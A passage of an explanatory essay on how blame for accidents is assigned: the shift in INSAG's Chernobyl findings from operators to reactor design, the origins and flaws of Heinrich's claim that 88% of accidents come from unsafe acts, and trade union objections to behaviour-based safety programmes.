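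In 1986, INSAG wrote that the turbine trip, which would have shut the reactor down automatically when the test began, "would have saved the reactor". By 1992 it accepted that the procedures required staff to block the trip at such low power, and that the trip might have destroyed the reactor at once because it worked by dropping the control rods. Dyatlov had estimated in a 1991 article for Nuclear Engineering International that the explosion would have come 36 seconds sooner.

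The revised analysis kept the charge that the operators ran the reactor with too low a margin. The procedures told staff to shut it down at 15 rods, and they had about eight. But INSAG-1, the 1986 account, was wrong about what the operators knew. It described an operator who got a printout just before the test, learned from it that too many rods were out, and carried on, which would have been close to reckless. According to the Soviet commission, the plant's computer had only stored the raw readings on tape. Nobody calculated the margin from them until after the accident, when specialists ran the tape at the Smolensk plant.

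The staff could hardly have followed the margin as it changed. The equipment that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control console and needed 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure from some 4,000 readings. Dyatlov says it took about five minutes, which would still have been too slow while conditions were changing. No alarm sounded when the margin ran low. The procedures treated the margin as a way of keeping the power evenly spread through the core and did not explain that the emergency shutdown depended on it.

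Still, a worker can break a rule without knowing its full purpose. INSAG thought the operator probably realized that xenon was reducing the margin, even if he didn't know the figure. On the morning of 25 April, the computer had already shown a margin of only 13.2 rods, and the staff had kept the reactor running, which the commission assumed they did deliberately. Dyatlov replied that the computer had left out 12 partly inserted rods and that the true margin was at least 15. The commission knew about the omission but still counted the continued operation as a violation.

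The commission found that the staff had violated the operating rules in four ways. They had let the reactivity margin fall too low, disabled the emergency cooling, run some of the pumps too fast, and failed to reset a trip that guarded against low water. The commission judged that only the low margin had helped to cause the disaster.

### What the designers already knew

Engineers had discovered the positive scram in late 1983, more than two years before the accident, during start-up tests at Ignalina, a Lithuanian plant with the same type of reactor. According to the Soviet commission, they also found it that winter at Chernobyl's fourth reactor.

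In December 1983 the Kurchatov Institute, which supervised the science behind the design, warned in a letter that the emergency shutdown could add reactivity under some conditions, and that more analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. In February 1984 the design institute proposed that operators should never fully raise more than 150 rods, and told the other plants to expect a restriction. Nobody imposed it, and INSAG wrote that the matter was apparently forgotten. The restriction might not have been enough, since the commission calculated that it would have allowed a margin of only three to five rods.

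An accident in 1975 at the Leningrad plant, the first plant with this type of reactor, had been an earlier warning. It damaged fuel and released radioactivity, and a ministry commission recommended work on a faster shutdown system. But the official explanation was a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel, and the staff at Chernobyl never learned what had really gone wrong.

The questions in the table also apply to the designers. Soviet regulations required the emergency system to stop the chain reaction quickly and reliably whenever an operator pressed the button. The design did not meet that requirement, and that failure probably destroyed the reactor. Another regulation required designers to list every departure from the safety rules and get each one authorized. They listed none, and the regulators approved the design. INSAG called it "reprehensible" that such a defect had gone uncorrected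 for so long.

The repairs support the same conclusion. Within six weeks of the accident, the Soviet authorities announced that they would put 30 additional absorbers in the core of each reactor of this type, double the minimum margin to 30 rods and keep nearly all the rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core. The commission remarked that these measures did not fit an official version that blamed the staff entirely, and if the authorities had believed that version, they would presumably have put more of their effort into the operators.

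### How the revision came about

Some Soviet specialists had the right explanation almost immediately. On 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov, a researcher at the Kurchatov Institute, wrote to its director that the core's design, not the staff's actions, had caused the accident. He sent the same explanation to the country's leaders on 9 May. At the end of the month, a group of experts from the power ministry listed the faulty control rods among the causes. The institute itself compared 13 possible scenarios with the plant's records and found that only the one involving the rods fitted. But two high-level meetings in June, chaired by the institute's director, gave little attention to such evidence and reduced the causes to staff errors, which was the explanation the delegation took to Vienna.

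When analysts abroad put the Soviet data into their own models, many could not reproduce such a violent surge from steam alone. They looked for another source of reactivity and suggested that the control rods had added it. Soviet experts first publicly acknowledged this effect at a conference in Vienna in the autumn of 1987.

Nikolai Steinberg (Shteynberg in INSAG's spelling) did the most to reopen the case. He was a former chief engineer at Chernobyl who had moved to the Soviet nuclear regulator. In an interview with Nuclear Engineering International decades later, he recalled telling the regulator's chairman in 1989 that he and his colleagues had evidence against the Vienna account. He said the chairman warned him that an investigation could have serious political consequences, but put him in charge of it.

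The design institute and the management of the Kurchatov Institute refused to give his commission the recordings from the reactor's instruments. The commission found them in the evidence from the criminal investigation, which the Supreme Court kept in a separate room because the papers were radioactive. The commission reported in 1991, and INSAG published the full report in 1992.

Steinberg had run the plant whose staff were accused, so he was not a neutral investigator. But he says that most of the important calculations came from institutes under the ministry responsible for the reactor, and that several of their specialists helped him. INSAG published his report alongside a second Soviet report, signed by the heads of those institutes, and he says the two do not differ in principle. That may overstate their agreement, because Dyatlov quotes the second report's claim that the design had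 ensured safety in every accident it was meant to cover.

It remains uncertain why the delegation gave the account it did. Steinberg says the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had blamed crude design errors that summer. He assumes the ministry then persuaded the government to hide this to protect the industry's reputation, but admits he doesn't know.

### The trial

A Soviet court tried six men in the town of Chernobyl in July 1987. It sentenced plant director Viktor Bryukhanov, chief engineer Nikolai Fomin and Dyatlov to ten years each. A shift supervisor, the head of the reactor workshop and a state inspector received shorter terms. The foreman who had ordered the shutdown and the young operator at the controls had both died of radiation injuries in May 1986.

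No designer stood trial with them. According to a note on Dyatlov in Nuclear Engineering International, the designers "appear to have gone almost entirely unpunished". Dyatlov, who had burns over 35% of his body and had received a very large radiation dose, went to prison in December 1986. The authorities released him in October 1990 because of his health.

Three of the six people the court punished were senior managers, and Dyatlov, who wrote the test programme, had much more say than a frontline worker. But relative to the design institute, the whole plant was on the front line, and the prosecution went no higher than the plant. The prosecution also ended before Soviet experts publicly acknowledged the defect in the rods, which their own institutes had known about since 1983.

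### What INSAG still held against the operators

INSAG-7 stated that it was not retracting INSAG-1. It described its change of view as a shift of balance, and it still considered critical actions of the operators "most ill judged". Its harshest criticism was of the staff for changing the test without approval when they knew the plant was not in the planned condition. It called these changes reprehensible, the same word it had used for the designers' failure to correct the rods. In its view, the staff should have stopped the test and had the changes properly evaluated.

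This criticism does not depend on what the operators knew about the rods, because anyone running a complicated plant can recognize that a test has gone off its plan. The Soviet commission did not excuse the staff, but it attributed their conduct to the industry's system of bonuses and penalties, which favoured output over safety, and to a long-standing habit of meeting the goal no matter what. The grid controller's request had also delayed the test by hours.

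INSAG's second argument is more open to dispute. It pointed out that with almost every rod fully raised, the emergency system would have been slow to act even if the rods had been properly designed. It wrote that avoiding such a state should be "second nature to any responsible operating staff" and to any designer who writes their instructions. But the commission noted that other types of reactor, including the other main Soviet type, did allow operators to raise the control rods fully. The Chernobyl operators may therefore have had no way to learn to avoid this state except from their own reactor's designers.

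### How "safety culture" changed between the two reports

In 1986 INSAG wrote that operating plants needed a "nuclear safety culture" to supplement their formal procedures, and that this should go together with "the necessary disciplinary measures". It called for better training, audits to prevent complacency, and a permanent awareness among all personnel that departing from procedures could be dangerous. INSAG thus introduced the phrase in an explanation that focused on the operators, and several of their supposed violations turned out not to be violations. Silbey's complaint that talk of safety culture focuses on the people with least authority fits this first use better than INSAG's later definition.

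In its 1992 report, INSAG extended the term "safety culture" to designers and regulators and attributed the accident to a "deficient safety culture" throughout Soviet nuclear power. The Soviet commission went further, arguing that the staff's ignorance of the reactor's dangers showed a lack of safety culture more in the designers and the operating organization than in the staff. Senior designers had kept insisting that the reactor was extremely safe, which made the staff complacent.

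INSAG conceded that switching off the emergency cooling was permissible in principle and had no effect on the accident, but it still cited this as evidence of a poor safety culture. The operators were no longer accused of breaking a rule in this instance, but they were still blamed for their attitudes, and that charge is much harder to answer. INSAG did have a point, because running a reactor for 11 hours without a vital safety system is careless whether or not the rules allow it. It also criticized the people who wrote the procedures, not only those who followed them.

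### Was the revised account still unfair?

In his 1995 article, Dyatlov accused INSAG of defending its first report at the staff's expense. He asked how operators were supposed to compensate for design errors they didn't know about, and why INSAG kept explaining the reactor's dangers to the operators when the designers should have removed those dangers. He particularly resented the suggestion that the shutdown had merely contributed to a power surge already under way. He said that the operators had pressed the shutdown button calmly, because the work was finished, and that this had caused the explosion. Steinberg agrees with him about why the button was pressed and what happened as a result, although in 1991 his commission had been unable to establish the reason.

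Dyatlov concluded that the design was the only cause of the accident. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and his own figures don't quite support it. He admitted that the staff had overlooked the fall in the margin from 15 rods to eight, and had "7 rods on their conscience". He calculated that the missing rods had strengthened the steam effect by only 0.14 percentage points, when it already stood at 2.5 to 3%. That may be correct, but it leaves out the margin's effect on the shutdown. By the commission's figures, pressing the emergency button still reduced reactivity slightly at 15 rods but increased it at seven. The missing rods may therefore have made the difference between a weak shutdown and an explosion. But Dyatlov had argued in 1991, fairly, that even 15 rods did not guarantee safety, and that no designer had told him what the number was for.

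He has better evidence for his view of the kind of people involved. Psychologists at a laboratory of the Soviet nuclear ministry studied the Chernobyl staff before and after the accident and found a fairly typical, mature and stable group of specialists. The commission summarized them as "no better, but no worse" than the staff of other Soviet plants. A study of personalities cannot show whether these people acted sensibly that night, but it counts against any explanation that relies on Chernobyl having had unusually reckless operators. It also suggests that replacing them would not have made the other plants much safer.

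INSAG also assumed that practices at Chernobyl were typical, and took this as evidence that safety culture was poor across the country. The commission saw it as a reason to examine the reactor more closely, and described how the same danger could have arisen without any action by the staff. The reactor might have been running at full power with a permitted margin of 26 rods when a disturbance made the automatic system cut the power to 200 or 300 MW. Within about an hour, xenon could have brought the margin below 15. The rules would then have required the operators to shut the reactor down, which could have destroyed it.

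## Where does the claim that workers cause most accidents come from?

When the Soviet delegation in Vienna blamed a group of operators for one accident, the broader claim that workers' own unsafe acts cause nearly all accidents was already half a century old. Lessin (2002), the health and safety coordinator of a Massachusetts trade union federation, reported in *Behavioural safety schemes* that consultants who sell behaviour-based safety programmes attribute 80% to 96% of accidents to such acts. Lessin wrote that union activists had traced these statistics to Herbert William Heinrich, an American insurance engineer. Heinrich's own figure, published in 1931, was 88%, which doesn't explain the top of the consultants' range.

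### How Heinrich got 88%

Heinrich worked for the Travelers Insurance Company from 1913 until he retired in 1956. From 1911, American states passed laws that made employers compensate injured workers, and employers bought insurance against the cost. Carsten Busch, a safety specialist who has studied Heinrich's papers, says in Safety Labs by Slice's *Revisiting Heinrich's impact on safety* that Travelers had about 400 to 450 safety engineers who inspected its clients' plants and gave advice. Clients who prevented accidents could pay lower premiums.

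In *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention* (1929), Heinrich complained that insurers' records were of little use to these engineers. If a lathe injured someone, the insurer filed the case under metal-working machines, then lathes, then gears. This helped the insurer set premiums but didn't explain the accident. Heinrich imagined an employee who removes the guard from a lathe against instructions and gets hurt. The cause, he wrote, "must be recorded as disregard of instruction". He was right that "gears" explains little, but he didn't ask why the employee removed the guard. He would presumably have recorded the magnet at the packaging plant the same way.

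Two years later he published *Industrial Accident Prevention*, which drew on 75,000 cases. He took 12,000 at random from insurers' closed claims and 63,000 from plant owners' records. He attributed 88% of accidents to unsafe acts and 10% to unsafe mechanical or physical conditions, and classed the other 2% as unpreventable.

In *Reviewing Heinrich*, Manuele (2011) checked all four editions of Heinrich's book to see how he had chosen between unsafe acts and unsafe conditions. From the second edition on, Heinrich explained that he had assigned each accident to one or the other: "in no case were both personal and mechanical causes charged". He also advised analysts to stop at "the first proximate and most easily prevented cause".

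### The records behind the figure

Nobody can now recode Heinrich's cases. Manuele, a retired safety executive, tried to find the research but couldn't. He asked Dan Petersen, who had co-written a fifth edition of Heinrich's book, and Petersen said he and his co-author had relied entirely on the earlier editions. Busch has since obtained many of Heinrich's papers and some original notes from Travelers. These documents help to explain how Heinrich thought, but checking the 88% would require the case records.

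Critics also distrust the people who wrote those records. The safety consultant Judith Erickson told Safety+Health, in *Examining the foundation*, that Heinrich had used reports completed by supervisors, some of whom "had a stake in blaming the employee". James Howe, a former safety official at the United Auto Workers union, thought Heinrich was probably "accurately reporting bad data". Busch, who is generally sympathetic to Heinrich, accepts that the data were biased, because someone who wants an insurer to pay is unlikely to write that the accident was their own fault. Manuele doubts that such files could support any count of causes, because insurance claim reports rarely had a place to enter causes. He also examined more than 1,700 investigation reports by supervisors and investigation teams, and found the information on causes inadequate in about 80% of them.

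An earlier American count gave very different results. Crystal Eastman investigated fatal accidents for the Pittsburgh Survey of 1907–08, a study of living and working conditions in the steel city. In a speech reproduced by the online archive Speaking While Female, she held the dead man or his fellow workers responsible for 30% of the deaths, the employer for 30%, both sides for 10% and nobody for the remaining 30%. By her count, workers were at least partly responsible for 40%. Eastman counted only deaths and relied largely on evidence from inquests, so her figures are not directly comparable with Heinrich's. Unlike Heinrich, though, she had a category for shared responsibility. She added that apparent carelessness was more often ignorance, or inattention caused by long hours and intense work.

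### One hundred accidents

Suppose a factory has 100 accidents in a year. In 86 of them, someone did something unsafe where there was also a physical hazard, such as reaching past a disabled machine guard to clear a jam. Two involved only an unsafe act, including one in which a man sprained his wrist wrestling with a colleague on a clear, dry floor. Ten involved only a hazardous condition, such as a storage rack that collapsed on a passer-by. The other two involved neither. Four analysts review the same 100 files, each using a different rule.

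| Coding rule | Unsafe act | Hazardous condition | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cause per accident; choose the act if there is one | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| One cause per accident; choose the condition if there is one | 2% | 96% | 2% |
| Split shared accidents half and half | 45% | 53% | 2% |
| Record everything present | 88% | 96% | 2% |

The first analyst arrives at exactly Heinrich's split and the second attributes almost none of the accidents to workers, though both have the same facts. The example can't show that Heinrich's 75,000 cases looked like this, but it shows that his result is compatible with a physical hazard in 96 out of 100 accidents.

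In real data, the share of accidents blamed on workers can vary even more depending on how an analyst chooses a single cause. Manuele quotes a National Safety Council manual on 91,773 injuries that Pennsylvania recorded in 1953. Hazardous conditions contributed to 94% of the fatal injuries and unsafe acts to 97%. An analyst who had to choose one cause for each death would have blamed unsafe acts for 97% of the deaths by always choosing the act, but for at most 6% by always choosing the condition, because only 6% of the deaths lacked a hazardous condition. For the nonfatal injuries, the figures are 93% and at most 8%. According to Manuele, Heinrich knew that other studies had found acts and conditions about equally often, but he kept his rule.

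Some investigators have worked with a rule close to the opposite of his. Manuele quotes 1994 guidance from the US Department of Energy, which told investigators not to hold a worker responsible for an "unsafe act" until they had shown that hazard analysis, supervision and the review of procedures were all adequate. The department reported finding few blameworthy acts by workers, a result the rule would be expected to produce.

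Heinrich's two categories also had no obvious place for the way a company organizes its work. Lessin describes the death of Brent Churchill, a lineman at a power company in Maine who was not wearing his insulating gloves. He had been trained and the gloves were available, but he had slept for five of his last 60 hours because the company had cut its line crews and imposed overtime during an ice storm. An analyst following Heinrich would have recorded that he wasn't wearing gloves. Even an analyst who looked for unsafe conditions rather than unsafe acts would have struggled to classify a shortage of linemen as a "mechanical or physical" condition.

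The same objection applies to a figure that Heinrich's critics prefer. A rule credited to the American quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming holds that 85% of the problems in any operation lie in the system, which management is responsible for, and 15% lie with the worker. Manuele endorses the rule and says his own review of more than 1,700 reports led him to a comparable conclusion, but he found the information on causes inadequate in most of those reports. Deming's rule also divides problems between management and workers when the two often share responsibility for them, so there is little reason to trust his 85% more than Heinrich's 88%.

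### Heinrich's triangle

A second set of figures made the focus on workers' behaviour seem able to prevent deaths as well as minor injuries. Heinrich estimated that out of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. He thought all three kinds had mostly the same causes, so a company that corrected enough small unsafe acts could expect to prevent serious accidents too.

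Manuele found that Heinrich had changed his description of the 330 accidents from one edition to the next without explanation. In the first edition, in 1931, Heinrich wrote that they all had "the same cause". In the second he described them only as "of the same kind", and in the third he added that they involved the same person. In the fourth, 28 years after the first, he said for the first time that the ratio came from a study of more than 5,000 cases. Manuele calculated that such a study would have required files on over 4,500 accidents in which nobody was hurt, and companies rarely kept such files.

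Heinrich's "major" injuries were also milder than the word suggests, because he included any case reported to an insurer or a state compensation official. Busch replies that Heinrich used the ratio to communicate and never called it a universal law. That rebuts people who treat 300–29–1 as a constant, but it doesn't address the evidence that minor and serious injuries can follow different trends. Between 1999 and 2003, claims above $50,000 fell by only about a fifth as much as claims below $2,000, according to American insurance data cited by Manuele.

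### The case for Heinrich

Heinrich's defenders can cite the Pennsylvania figures, in which more than nine in ten injuries involved an unsafe act. A safety programme that ignored behaviour would overlook something present in almost every case. Bob LoMastro, a safety trainer, told Safety+Health that an unsafe act need not be deliberate, since the worker may have had poor training or the wrong tools.

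Heinrich also argued, in one of his ten "axioms", that management should assume responsibility for preventing accidents because it has the best opportunity and ability to do so. SAFTENG's *Safety Thought of the Week…Defending Heinrich again* reproduces a 1943 text for warehouse operators in which he repeated that unsafe acts cause the great majority of injuries, but recommended correcting mechanical hazards first. That order is close to the hierarchy of controls that safety professionals use now.

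In *Heinrich's Local Rationality*, Busch (2019) found that some modern safety writers attribute views to Heinrich that his texts don't support. He suspects that a new movement in safety needed a villain. He also points out that Heinrich wrote mainly for top managers, for whom accident prevention was a new burden, and gave them simple, memorable tools and ratios.

Still, some of Heinrich's own words support Manuele. Heinrich called "man failure" the heart of the problem and concluded that "methods of control must be directed toward man failure". He gave employers the chief burden of preventing accidents, but confined the practical use of psychology to employees. He seems to have held managers responsible for safety while expecting them to achieve much of it by correcting workers. This view is kinder to workers than his reputation suggests, but it can still lead managers to reprimand a worker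 when the equipment needs changing.

### A cause and the best place to prevent it

A company could not tell what to fix from a count of unsafe acts, even a perfectly reliable one. In the invented factory, stopping every unsafe act would prevent 88 accidents and removing every hazard would prevent 96. These figures add up to 184 because both include the 86 accidents that either remedy would prevent.

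No real programme stops every unsafe act or removes every hazard. Suppose retraining eliminates a fifth of unsafe acts, while better guards eliminate half of the hazards. Retraining prevents about 18 accidents and the guards prevent 48. If the guards removed only a tenth of the hazards, they would prevent about ten, and retraining would be the better choice. The 88% is the upper limit on what changing behaviour could achieve. The choice of remedy depends on how well each one works, how long it lasts and what it costs, and a count of causes doesn't measure any of these.

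Dekker (2014), in *Employees*, recounts that during the Second World War practically all US Army Air Force pilots, whatever their skill and experience, reported making errors with cockpit controls. In 1947 the researchers Fitts and Jones analysed 460 "pilot error" experiences. Although a pilot had by definition erred in every one, they concluded that it should be possible to eliminate a large proportion of such accidents by "designing equipment in accordance with human requirements".

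Lessin describes an industrial laundry in Massachusetts that had already tried to change workers' behaviour. It trained them in three languages never to put their hands into a jammed machine, and put up signs in all three. Workers were supposed to stop the machine and call maintenance. But the laundry had cut its maintenance staff, who took between 20 minutes and two hours to come. The lost output counted against the worker, and anyone who missed the daily quota could lose their job. Hiring a mechanic or leaving the waiting time out of the quota might have helped more than adding signs.

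Sometimes the best way to reduce injuries doesn't address a cause of the accident. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (1974), an article on public health, criticized the old idea of "accident prevention" for overlooking the many ways to make injuries rarer or milder even when a collision can't be prevented. One of these is emergency care, since a faster ambulance may save the driver after a crash.

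Heinrich's method obscured this distinction because choosing the "most easily prevented" cause already involves a judgment about remedies. Telling a worker to be careful nearly always looks easier than rebuilding a machine, so analysts will tend to choose unsafe acts. It is therefore circular to cite the total number of accidents attributed to unsafe acts as evidence that companies should concentrate on workers.

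### Who still uses the figures

People still cite Heinrich's 88% figure despite several attempts to get rid of it. Bruce Main, an engineer who advises companies on safe design, told Safety+Health in 2011 about an insurance broker who told managers in a sales pitch that unsafe acts cause 85% to 95% of accidents. Main worried that managers who believed this would buy the insurance and not fix the hazards. INCLEAN repeated the 88% figure for readers in the Australian cleaning trade in *Heinrich's theory of accident causation*. Dunlap, Basford and Smith (2019), in *Restructuring Heinrich*, described his findings as the basis of modern safety management teaching.

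Academics cite Heinrich more than they used to. Busch (2021), in *Preventing Industrial Accidents*, counted an average of fewer than five citations of Heinrich's book a year from 1970 to 1999, and 170 in 2019. Many may come from critics, or from authors who feel they ought to mention him. Researchers also publish far more about safety now.

At least one prominent seller of behavioural programmes has changed his mind. Thomas Krause wrote in 1990 that 80% to 90% of incidents result from behaviour and the rest from equipment and facilities. Manuele quotes him in 2005 withdrawing that division as "not useful" and saying it can be harmful.

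## Why do trade unions oppose behaviour-based safety?

The dispute with trade unions continued after Krause changed his mind, because the unions object to the programmes themselves as well as to the figures consultants have used to sell them.

### How a programme works

Suppose the packaging plant buys a behaviour-based safety programme after the accident with the rollers. A consultant helps a group of operators write a list of "critical behaviours". Lessin says that such lists inevitably include items like "proper body position", "staying out of the line of fire" and using protective equipment. This plant's list has five items: wear gloves, wear safety glasses, hold the handrail, bend your knees when lifting, and keep your hands away from moving rollers.

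The company trains some operators as observers. An observer watches a colleague for 15 minutes and marks each item on a checklist as safe or at risk. According to *Behavioural Safety* (2010), a briefing from Britain's Trades Union Congress, the observer then usually praises whatever the colleague did safely and goes through the unsafe acts one by one until the colleague agrees to try something different. The observer also writes down the colleague's reasons for the unsafe acts. A steering committee, which often includes worker representatives appointed by the union or by management, looks for patterns in the forms and sends recommendations to senior managers. If operators kept their hands clear in 380 of 400 checks, the committee might post a score of 95% on the noticeboard and set a target of 98%.

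Some companies leave out the conversation. In *What are we to make of safe behaviour programs?*, the Australian sociologist Hopkins describes a version in which a few observers count unsafe acts and report only the totals to the group. Other companies add rewards or penalties. *Behaviour Based Safety*, by the Ontario workers' training centre WHSC, lists follow-ups ranging from compliments and prizes to drug tests and dismissal.

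### Antecedents, behaviour and consequences

The programmes use applied behaviour analysis, a branch of psychology that explains behaviour by what comes just before and after it. An antecedent, such as a sign or an instruction, prompts the behaviour. A consequence follows the behaviour and makes the person more or less likely to repeat it.

Earplugs, for example, are uncomfortable immediately, while deafness takes years to develop. *Critical Success Factors for Behavior Based Safety Programs* (Geller, DePasquale and colleagues, 1998) summarizes a 1980 study in which researchers used hearing tests to show metalworkers how much hearing they had lost, which made the distant harm feel more immediate. The workers wore earplugs more often and were still doing so five months later.

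The same analysis applies to the magnet at the packaging plant. The antecedent is a jam when the shift is already behind its quota. The behaviour is holding the magnet to the switch. The consequence is that the worker saves five minutes every time, while injuries are rare. Anyone who took this analysis seriously would want to shorten the restart or lower the quota, since either would reduce the reward for using the magnet.

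The theory also applies to supervisors. In another 1980 study that Geller and his colleagues list, researchers gave six production supervisors feedback about physical hazards, and the hazards became less common. So companies that use the theory don't have to concentrate on frontline workers, but unions complain that they nearly always do.

### The employer's duty

The IUF, an international federation of food workers' unions, opposes any programme that shifts responsibility for safety from the employer to the worker. The IUF's *Behaviour-Based Safety Programs* (2019) quotes a Nestlé policy stating that whenever an accident occurs, "the root causes can be traced to someone's behaviour". Workers Uniting, an alliance of the United Steelworkers in North America and Unite in Britain and Ireland, made the same complaint in a joint statement, which the trade magazine ISHN reported in *Global union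 rejects "behavioral safety"* (2011).

Workers Uniting and the TUC add that many "pure" behavioural programmes do not comply with British or European law. The law requires employers to avoid risks where they can, combat the rest at source, and put collective protection before individual protection. A company that relies on observing workers and giving them gloves starts with individual measures instead.

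This argument is good against a company that has skipped the earlier steps, but weaker against one that runs observations in addition to a proper risk assessment. Under the 1989 European directive, the legal duty stays with the employer whatever programme the company runs.

Behaviour-based safety can change people's everyday sense of whose job safety is. After a union seminar in 2005, the Victorian Trades Hall Council (VTHC), which represents unions in the Australian state of Victoria, helped to write a kit for safety representatives called *Behaviour Based Safety Programs*. In one exercise, workers list what their employer has the final say over and what they have the final say over themselves. The sample answer gives the employer more than 20 items, including staffing, hours, tools, maintenance and the budget. It gives the workers one, "how I work", and the kit notes that even this depends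 on the time, training and equipment they get.

### Hazards that stay where they are

According to the TUC, an unsafe act cannot injure anyone unless there is a hazard, so employers should remove the hazard first. It recommends fitting a guillotine with a proper guard rather than teaching workers to keep their hands clear. Lessin argues that behavioural programmes reverse this order, replacing well-designed workstations with "proper body position" and quieter machines with earplugs.

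Jamie West, a nickel miner in Sudbury, Ontario, told the journalist Lydersen in *From Sudbury to Chicago, Complaints About ‘Blame the Worker’ Safety* that a man had broken his leg on a broken stair. West said that instead of fixing the stair, the company, Vale, disciplined him for not seeing that it was broken. This is one union member's account, and the article includes no reply from Vale about the incident.

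Observers are also unlikely to notice harm that develops slowly. The VTHC kit points out that watching someone work reveals nothing about the effects of benzene fumes or silica dust. Lessin suspects that employers have a financial reason to overlook this, because about 95% of American workers' compensation cases are for injuries rather than illnesses.

The union argument proves less than it seems to because, although nobody gets hurt without a hazard, employers can't remove every hazard. Someone has to climb the pole to repair a power line, and how they do it will always matter. The TUC accepts this. In its briefing, it asks whether unions should ignore attempts to change behaviour, answers "Absolutely not", and supports training once the employer has controlled the risks.

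### Injuries that nobody reports

Lessin's most serious charge is that the programmes discourage workers from reporting injuries. She writes that even where managers promise not to discipline anyone, injured workers are often interrogated about what they did wrong, which they can avoid by not reporting the injury.

Prizes add pressure from colleagues. A Brazilian organizer told Lydersen that miners at a Vale mine worked in teams of 10 to 12, and that each team received rice and beans for their families at the end of the month only if no member had been injured.

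Lessin describes a Massachusetts plant where a "safety bingo" game rewarded workers when nobody reported an injury, and anyone who did report one had to take a drug test. An unguarded machine there crushed a worker to death. She says workers had not been reporting minor injuries on the same machine, and that reports could have led the company to guard it. That is plausible, though managers should have been able to see that the machine had no guard without waiting for a report.

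Some American employers directly punish workers for being injured. Under one points system that Lessin describes, a worker gets one point for an injury that needs only medical care and five for an injury that causes lost time. Workers are dismissed at thirty points, so six lost-time injuries are enough. "Accident repeater" programmes begin with counselling and lead to dismissal after a few more injuries.

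Hopkins shows how such a programme can punish workers for bad luck. He imagines 1,000 workers who have about 200 minor injuries in a year. If the injuries fell entirely at random, 819 workers would have none, 164 would have one, 16 would have two and one would have three. The company would identify 17 repeaters with 35 injuries between them. The following year, those 17 could expect three or four injuries between them. If the company had sent them all for counselling, it would probably credit the counselling for the drop, even though chance alone would explain it.

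The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, passed resolutions against "blame-the-worker" programmes in 1999 and 2001. It called such practices illegal because federal law protects workers who report injuries, and it encouraged unions to help members file complaints when they lost a prize or had to take a drug test for reporting one.

### Workers watching workers

The IUF opposes programmes that require or encourage workers to observe and report on one another, arguing that this pits them against each other. Lessin explains that this happens because observers get time away from the job and a special status, while the people they watch feel scrutinized. Lessin adds that full-time coordinators, whom the union sometimes appoints, get an office, conference trips and access to management, and come to have a stake in the programme.

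*Blame the Worker or Fix the Safety Hazard?*, published by UE, a union of American electrical and machine workers, describes a hypothetical company that starts each week with a $1,000 prize. Each time the company catches someone without ear protection, it deducts $100 and posts that person's name, then it raffles off what is left. Because the scheme counts behaviour rather than injuries, it doesn't reward workers for hiding injuries, but it does give them a reason to resent a colleague who forgets their earplugs.

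Unions also fear that the steering committee will replace workers' elected safety representatives. The VTHC kit accuses employers of using these representatives to "tame" them or make them redundant. The TUC reminds its members that they keep their right to a separate safety committee even if their representatives also sit on the steering committee.

Lessin adds that managers sometimes ignore the union's requests to fix a problem, then fix it when it comes up through the programme, and that this undermines the union. The fix still helps the worker who was at risk. Lessin also writes that anything which damages solidarity damages the union's power, so the opposition is about power as well as injuries.

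Bourne (2024), in *A trade union perspective on the New Zealand health and safety system*, cites a Canadian study of construction firms in which union membership was associated with a 25% lower rate of lost-time injury claims. This association can't show that unions prevented the injuries, and Bourne doesn't discuss behavioural programmes. But if strong unions do make workplaces safer, a programme that weakens them makes workplaces less safe in a way that its own checklists will not record.

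### How culture became a selling point

In their 1998 paper, Geller and his colleagues reviewed 23 evaluations of behavioural programmes and complained that none explained how to make such a programme a permanent part of an organization's culture. The lead author, E. Scott Geller, is a psychologist at Virginia Tech and a senior partner in the consulting firm Safety Performance Solutions. WHSC lists the firm among the leading sellers of behavioural programmes, under the product name "Total Safety Culture". According to Railroad Workers United, a campaign group of members from several North American rail unions, the Union Pacific railroad bought a programme of that name.

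This language is still in use. A year after the 2010 BP oil spill, the Association for Psychological Science's press release about Geller's work, *Taking Safety Personally*, said that there is almost never one person to blame for an injury. It urged companies to develop a culture in which workers feel able to raise concerns about each other's safety. Plant Services' recent podcast interview with Geller, *A psychologist's reflections on workplace safety*, presents behaviour-based safety alongside trust, commitment and "safety culture".

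A programme to change safety culture is easier to sell than a claim that workers cause 95% of accidents, because a culture belongs to everyone and changing it doesn't seem to accuse anybody. But the observers may still be filling in the same checklist about the same operators. In its kit, the VTHC therefore tells representatives to treat "workplace or safety culture" as a warning sign when they hear it in a sales pitch.

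HSE's guidance page *Behavioural safety* rejects another common argument for behaviour-based safety, that industry has already made its big gains from engineering and management systems and that the next gains will come from behaviour. It points out that major accidents still happen through failures of engineering and management. Like Silbey, HSE finds that culture surveys usually concentrate on frontline staff.

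The TUC is less suspicious of the word. It says many British schemes called "behavioural safety" are just training and consultation, which safety representatives welcome. It tells representatives to support genuine attempts to change the safety culture if the union is involved, and it wants those attempts to include the culture of management.

### What the proponents reply

In the column *Management methods that do more harm than good*, Geller (2013) conceded that union leaders objected "vehemently and justifiably" when trainers marketed their programmes with the 95% figure in the 1980s and early 1990s. He also criticized managers who suspend workers without pay after repeated infractions, and incentives that lead employees to hide injuries so that their group can get a reward.

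Geller's defence is that a good programme does none of this. In *Behavioral Safety Analysis*, he argued that an injury analysis should avoid fault-finding and look beyond the individual worker. More recently, in *Dig deeper into system factors behind at-risk actions*, he said that the conversation after an observation should help people understand why someone took a risk and which "system factors" to change. In the version he recommends in *Building Employee Trust*, teams of workers write the checklists themselves instead of receiving them from a manager.

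Geller and his colleagues found that all 23 programmes researchers had tested by 1998 were "essentially top-down", because outside researchers or senior managers chose which behaviours to change, with little involvement from the workers concerned. Even a programme that involves workers can bypass their union, since a manager can pick enthusiastic volunteers to write a checklist without consulting anyone the workforce elected.

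Still, Geller's reply deals with several of the union claims. A company can run observations without prizes for injury-free months, points systems or punishment, so objections to these apply to badly run programmes. Employers can also, in principle, avoid neglecting hazards. Before a site starts a behavioural programme, HSE wants it to have identified all its hazards, applied the hierarchy of controls, and provided enough staff and accurate procedures. If employers met those conditions, the unions would have much less to complain about.

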